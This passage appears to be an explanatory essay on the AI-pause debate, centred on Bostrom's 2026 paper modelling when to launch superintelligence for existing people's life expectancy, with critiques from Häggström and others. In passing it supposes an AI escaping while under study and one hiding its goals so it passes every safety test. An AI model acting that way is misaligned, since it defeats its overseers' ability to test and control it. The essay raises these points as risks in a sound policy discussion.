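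Yudkowsky extended his argument to biology with a quip, the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Taken literally, this would lower the threshold by 33 points during a fifty-year halt. People waiting for safe AI would therefore need strong defences against other technologies, and perhaps more surveillance than a ban on AI alone requires.

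### Predictions and values

Yudkowsky told the others, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." He was right about much of the discussion. None of the four wanted AI to wipe out humanity, and they disagreed about factual questions such as whether different AIs would all turn on people, whether layers of safeguards would hold and whether inspectors could find hidden data centres.

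More's objection about liberty is also partly factual. He predicts that a ban would need authoritarian control, while Yudkowsky and Soares predict that it would not. Even if they settled that question, they might still disagree. If they agreed that a ban would lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points but create a 20% chance of a permanent dictatorship, the ban would be worthwhile only to someone who considered the dictatorship less than half as bad as extinction, and people can differ about that without disagreeing on any fact. More wrote in 2000 that "mere survival" is not enough.

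The difference in values would matter much less if the critics shared Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger. If the ban lowered the chance of extinction by 90 percentage points, it would be worthwhile even to someone who thought permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction. Many libertarians could also support it on principle, since they do not think anyone has a right to run an experiment that will probably kill other people. These differences would hardly affect the decision at the level of risk Yudkowsky expects, which may be why he saw little disagreement about values, but they affect it a great deal at the lower levels More finds plausible.

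Prisco, who was not on the panel, differs from Yudkowsky more deeply. He believes humanity has a cosmic duty to create superintelligent "mind children", and in Mindplex he writes that this makes it "mandatory" for people like him to oppose any ban on superintelligence research. If he means this literally, no estimate of the risk could change his mind. He does say that sudden human extinction shouldn't happen, but he compares the danger to the chance of meeting a random gunman, which doesn't keep him at home. However, he goes out because that chance is tiny. He would presumably stay home if he thought it was 50%, so his view may depend on his estimate of the risk after all.

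### Who counts as a transhumanist

In his account of the January discussion, Mindplex's Prisco describes a "growing tension between 'doomers' and transhumanists" and counts himself among the transhumanists. That division puts Yudkowsky outside the group, although he and Soares say they dream of transhumanist futures. Prisco also calls Yudkowsky an icon of the extropians' list, which he describes as the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. He says he prefers the young Yudkowsky, who wrote in the 1990s that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are".

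Prisco's contrast makes the warnings seem foreign to transhumanism. Opponents of transhumanism have the opposite incentive, and they use Yudkowsky's transhumanism to discredit the warnings. A Truthdig caption lists Yudkowsky and Soares among "the world's leading transhumanists" as a reason not to listen to them about AI safety. Farrell (2025), reviewing Adam Becker's book, likewise emphasises the "glorious transhumanist future" that Yudkowsky and his peers expect if AI goes well.

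Nobody has the authority to decide who counts as a transhumanist. Max More, who gave the word its modern sense, did not make support for rapid AI development a condition. Humanity+ can decide who joins its board or speaks at its events, and it invited Yudkowsky to speak. Yudkowsky's description of himself as a transhumanist is some evidence that he is one, but it would not be enough if he opposed life extension and human enhancement.

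The better test of whether someone is a transhumanist is whether they hold the beliefs that the word normally stands for. Yudkowsky passes because he wants people to overcome ageing and limited intelligence. He would start with human enhancement, which is closer to the traditional transhumanist programme than building a machine is. Prisco also passes, because the Transhumanist Declaration does not forbid hoping for AI successors. A person can hope for what transhumanists want and still forecast disaster, so someone can be both a "transhumanist" and a "doomer".

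## Bostrom's 2026 argument from the lives of existing people

Yudkowsky and Soares want to postpone superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone. Nick Bostrom has warned of the same danger for more than twenty years, but in early 2026 he argued that people now alive may have good reason to accept that risk even if it is high. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out when to launch a superintelligence if all that matters is how long and how well existing people live. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, along with stranger questions such as whether we live in a simulation.

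### Deaths from ageing and the comparison with surgery

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. Andreessen and Max More had already cited such deaths as a reason not to delay AI, and Bostrom tries to calculate how much risk from AI these deaths would justify. He expects an aligned superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

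Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Without an operation, a patient with severe heart disease will probably survive any given day but can expect to live only a few more months. The operation might kill her at once or give her many healthy years. She might sensibly wait a short time for a better surgeon.

This comparison describes each person's situation better than Russian roulette does, because a player can avoid the danger by putting down the gun, but nobody can avoid old age that way. It describes humanity's situation less well, because humanity does not have a fatal disease. New people have always replaced those who died, and a failed launch would end that too.

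Some defenders of the paper add that a pause would actively harm the sick, just as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient. The gunman does cause harm, but stopping the surgeon would be right if the operation had a serious chance of blowing up the hospital, so this argument also depends on the size of the risk.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it people have an average of 40 years left to live, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's annual chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. Life expectancy is then 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

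If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people can already expect. The length of the new lifespan matters little as long as it is very long, since at 700 years the limit on risk would still be 94%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

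In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said the model shows only that, under the given assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. He warned against reading this as a claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model does not account for how the gains are distributed, or for the fact that many people would value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth.

The warning is necessary because an average can rise even when disaster is almost certain. If launching carried a 96% risk of killing everyone immediately, it would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Someone could do this calculation correctly and still refuse the gamble.

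### Waiting while safety improves

People can also wait for researchers to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, and that people die at a constant annual rate of *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, until a successful launch reduces the rate to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

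Here *r* is the speed of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Annual fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If safety hardly improves, people die during the wait and the launch becomes little safer. If it does not improve at all, *r* is zero and the limit is 97% again. If it improves very quickly, the work is soon done. The longest waits are favoured when the rate of progress is between these extremes.

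A simpler calculation, which is not in Bostrom's paper, shows what a delay has to achieve. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Assume that the risk from launching now is 20%, and that a successful launch would end ordinary deaths at once. Launching now gives everyone an 80% chance of survival. After a year's wait, 99.25% of people are still alive, so the launch must have at least an 80.6% chance of success for them to be as well off on average:

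0.9925 × 0.806 ≈ 0.80

The delay therefore benefits people now alive only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, from 20% to below 19.4%. The threshold is less than 0.75 points because a fifth of those who die during the wait would have died in an immediate launch anyway.

On Bostrom's assumptions, the same delay would have to cut the risk by about two percentage points, because his annual death rate is more than three times the real one. A constant rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years, but it assumes the same chance of dying each year, when most people die late in life. In his model, 22% of people die within ten years, compared with about 7% at the present death rate.

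His model therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, replacing his death rate with 0.75% lengthens the best wait from 9 years to 20. The right answer is probably in between, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they get older.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time. The formulas in his appendices give the following results for the same example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The last column shows the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching.

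| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch | Limit for now or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| Life is twice as good after a successful launch | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

Discounting means caring less about a benefit the later it comes. At an ordinary rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This reduces the limit from 97% to 44%, so the limit depends heavily on the discount rate. People should also wait longer, because discounting makes centuries of extra life much less attractive while dying next year is still nearly as bad as before.

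A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. If life became ten times as good, the best wait in the third row would fall to 4.1 years, but no improvement, however large, could bring it below 3.6. When the improvement is large enough, the best wait depends almost entirely on the chance of living to enjoy it, and in this example some waiting still raises that chance.

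Discounting can also shorten the best wait. If life is twice as good after the launch, discounting at 3% reduces the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because impatient people don't want to postpone the better life.

The last complication is risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die at once. Bostrom uses studies of how people value length of life to estimate that doubling those years makes them only about 67% more valuable, so a person would refuse the toss. Accounting for this caution lengthens the wait. However, the studies are about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value additional years after living for centuries.

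### Priority for the worse off

These models treat everyone alike, but the same delay could easily be good for a young person and bad for an old one, who is more likely to die while waiting. If the risk is 20% and one in twenty 80-year-olds dies each year, a year's wait must cut the risk by about four percentage points to benefit them. For a healthy 20-year-old, the required cut is less than 0.06 points.

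Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody who is badly off. Bostrom argues that their view favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and often less time to wait. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The argument partly depends on whether the old count as worse off than the young. They do if we count the years a person has left, but not if we count the years already enjoyed. Bostrom rejects the second standard. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just from having lived for less time.

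A more serious difficulty for Bostrom is the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. The old would then have little to gain from superintelligence, while the young could lose the normal lifespan they expect, so the best date for launching it would be much later. Bostrom replies that old age seems less valuable because it brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is a good reply, and a transhumanist who agrees with Yudkowsky that life has no age limit would find it hard to reject.

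### Why the answer differs from that of 2003

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years in "Astronomical Waste" depended on counting future people, and his 2026 argument differs mostly because it leaves them out. If the risk is 20% and humanity could otherwise expect a billion good years, cutting the risk to 19% is worth a delay of about 12 million years. For people now alive, the same cut is worth a delay of about 20 months, because they gain only if fewer than about 1.2% of them die during the wait (0.80/0.81 is about 98.8%).

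The larger figure also assumes that nothing else could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of AI against other dangers and found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. If those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the same percentage point is worth about 12 years rather than 12 million. That is still about seven times as long as 20 months, because a person is much more likely to die in any given year than humanity is. Binder drew the worrying conclusion that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks than humanity should.

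Bostrom had long recognised that existing people have more reason to hurry. He conceded it in 2003 and returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of the book, summarises his point that the person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. But he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad on the impersonal view. In 2026 he added a detailed calculation for the person-affecting view, and chose to publish it without one for the impersonal view.

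The guide adds that people who hold the person-affecting view should fear catastrophe again once they have a reasonable chance of living very long lives by other means. Bostrom agrees. Suppose people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. He argues that it might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because five years at the present death rate and 45 at a tenth of it would bring only as many deaths as 9.5 years at the present rate. In that case, the half-century halt that Yudkowsky and Soares may need would be much easier to defend.

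Readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits it could change the best date considerably. He replied that longevity research has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The complaint is fair, because he models progress in AI safety in great detail but gives much less detail on the main alternative way of saving the same lives.

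### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom divides the wait into the time before developers can build artificial general intelligence and any deliberate pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first weeks or months, then 25% a year for about another year, then 5% or 10% a year for several years, and finally 2% a year.

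The threshold of 0.6 percentage points a year shows why Bostrom favours a short pause. If the risk is 20%, progress that cuts the risk by 70% a year removes about two points in the first month, which is well worth waiting for. Progress at 2% a year removes only 0.4 points in a year, so existing people would do better to launch. Progress at 5% a year removes one point, which justifies waiting at the real death rate but not at the one Bostrom assumes. His choice of death rate could therefore determine whether the best pause lasts for one year or several.

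In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months or a few years. If people could also choose how quickly to reach the point where a pause is most useful, they should often speed up. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Developers may not know when they have reached the point where Bostrom wants them to pause, so they could keep putting it off until the next system, as with Amodei's argument about 2023. Bostrom's model also places the danger of a rogue AI at the moment of launch. But a system powerful enough to need careful study might escape while people are studying it, which is a reason to slow down before building it as well as afterwards.

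Bostrom also considers safety tests. In this model, people don't know how dangerous the system is and consider seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. A test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. If people tested the system immediately, a single pass would lower their average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure would raise it to about 80%. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

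Basing the launch date on evidence is sensible, but a system that hid its goals during tests would pass every time, so people would launch it sooner.

### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom warns that his models treat the launch date as if somebody could simply turn a knob to set it. Real pauses could go wrong in many ways, including these:

- Governments might pause too early, find that nothing happens, and be less willing to pause when it would help.
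- Badly designed rules might slow useful products and take up researchers' time without reducing the real danger.
- Development might continue in secret, in less cooperative countries, or in military projects exempt from the pause.
- Chips and methods might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If computing power doubled every year, developers would have 32 times as much after five years.
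- Governments might build a system of control that makes the world more totalitarian.
- A temporary pause might become permanent. If the people in charge are always healthy adults who can afford to wait a few more decades, each new group of them may postpone the launch again.

This list does not show how likely each failure is, and some of them cannot happen together. For example, a pause that drives all the work underground will not also prevent superintelligence permanently. Some readers thought that a pause in 2026 could hardly be too early, even if one in 2023 would have been. Bostrom accepts that campaigning for a pause might also do some good, such as by making governments more willing to pay for safety research.

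Bostrom thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. It needs no new government powers, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he writes that any lead is now only a few months, whereas the best pause in his models can last for years. To pause that long, developers would need an agreement with their rivals. He considers a short agreed pause between the United States and China possible, perhaps with inspectors to check that the largest AI centres are idle. He is more worried about a strict worldwide prohibition, because if it lasted too long, development could not continue anywhere else.

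### Häggström's objections and the question of consent

The paper shocked Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he observes that Bostrom still believes in the danger and has not joined the successionists. He objects that Bostrom reaches his conclusion by leaving out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also notes that the models sometimes favour launching at once despite a 95% risk. In the simple timing model, this happens only if waiting would make the launch almost no safer.

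Häggström also thinks that Bostrom measures the wrong thing, because most people want more than to maximise their years of healthy life. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is right, launching AI for people's own good would be paternalistic, and it would have a high chance of killing them.

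His most important objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He asks for the agreement of a solid majority, because requiring everybody on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. Bostrom answered a similar objection in the online discussion. He said that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but somebody can still analyse the options to inform her choice. In the same way, one can work out how different launch dates would affect people without deciding who should choose the date.

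Bostrom is right that a calculation can inform a decision without replacing it. But everybody would have this operation at the same time. An 80-year-old who wants it cannot have it unless a 20-year-old who refuses it has it too, and averaging their life expectancies does not give either the right to decide for the other.

Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can tell anyone who criticises the reckless conclusion that it is only what one ethical view implies. Bostrom has said almost exactly this, writing that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct and that it is not necessarily the view he would endorse all things considered. He suggested that it might be part of a more complex view, or one party in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly whose members represent different ethical theories. He added that his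 earlier papers had worked out the consequences of the impersonal view in the same way.

Philosophers often do this, and it is useful to know what a widely held view implies. But Bostrom's wording sometimes goes further. In his abstract, he mentions the person-affecting stance once and then writes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared the abstract with readers of a popular economics blog that February, and anyone who missed the qualification could take the rest as advice. Bostrom conceded that people would probably quote the paper misleadingly.

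### Unequal shares of the gains and the deaths

Another critic started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that his probability of doom can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, yet it would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild. The critic concluded that anybody who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble at least as bad.

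Bostrom replied that the model leaves out distribution, and that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. He added that choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone the same chance but very unequal results, which some people consider bad in itself. These differences between the two plans are real, but the one between killing and allowing is smaller for a company that launches a system it expects to kill people than for a citizen who doesn't campaign against it.

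The gains might also be unequal. If only one person in ten received the new medicine after a successful launch, and the others still had 40 years left, average life expectancy would be 176 years. Launching would then raise the average at any risk of death below 77%, but nine people in ten would be accepting up to that risk in return for nothing. Bostrom's argument that the poor should want an early launch is convincing only if they can expect to receive the medicine.

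Some readers feared outcomes worse than death, in which a few powerful people control an obedient superintelligence and can do whatever they like to everybody else. Bostrom, on the other hand, points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, which would make the tolerable risk of misalignment higher than his figures suggest. Survival would be a comfort only if the survivors' lives were good, which he assumes in his models.

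### Caring about children and the survival of the world

Existing people also care about others. Bostrom recognises that a dying woman might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren. But he argues that young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so the two effects roughly cancel out. This may be true of relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the grandchildren she still hopes to have and the many people who would be horrified by the end of the world even if it came after their own deaths.

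Bostrom accepted in the discussion that people have such preferences, and said that they belong in the analysis he had postponed. He also argued that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and often leave large debts to the next generation. But governments can care less about future people and still care about extinction. They plan for centuries when they bury nuclear waste, and hardly any politician would be indifferent if everyone became infertile, even if nobody now alive would die any sooner.

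To test how much difference a little concern for the future would make, the same critic supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations, and asked how long they would then be willing to wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's simple timing model implies that people who care only about themselves should wait about 9 years. They would then launch at a risk of 32%, with a life expectancy of about 774 years. People willing to give up 10% of that, leaving about 696 years, could wait until year 22, when the risk would be 16%. They would still expect to live more than 17 times as long as people do now, and would have halved the chance that nobody comes after them.
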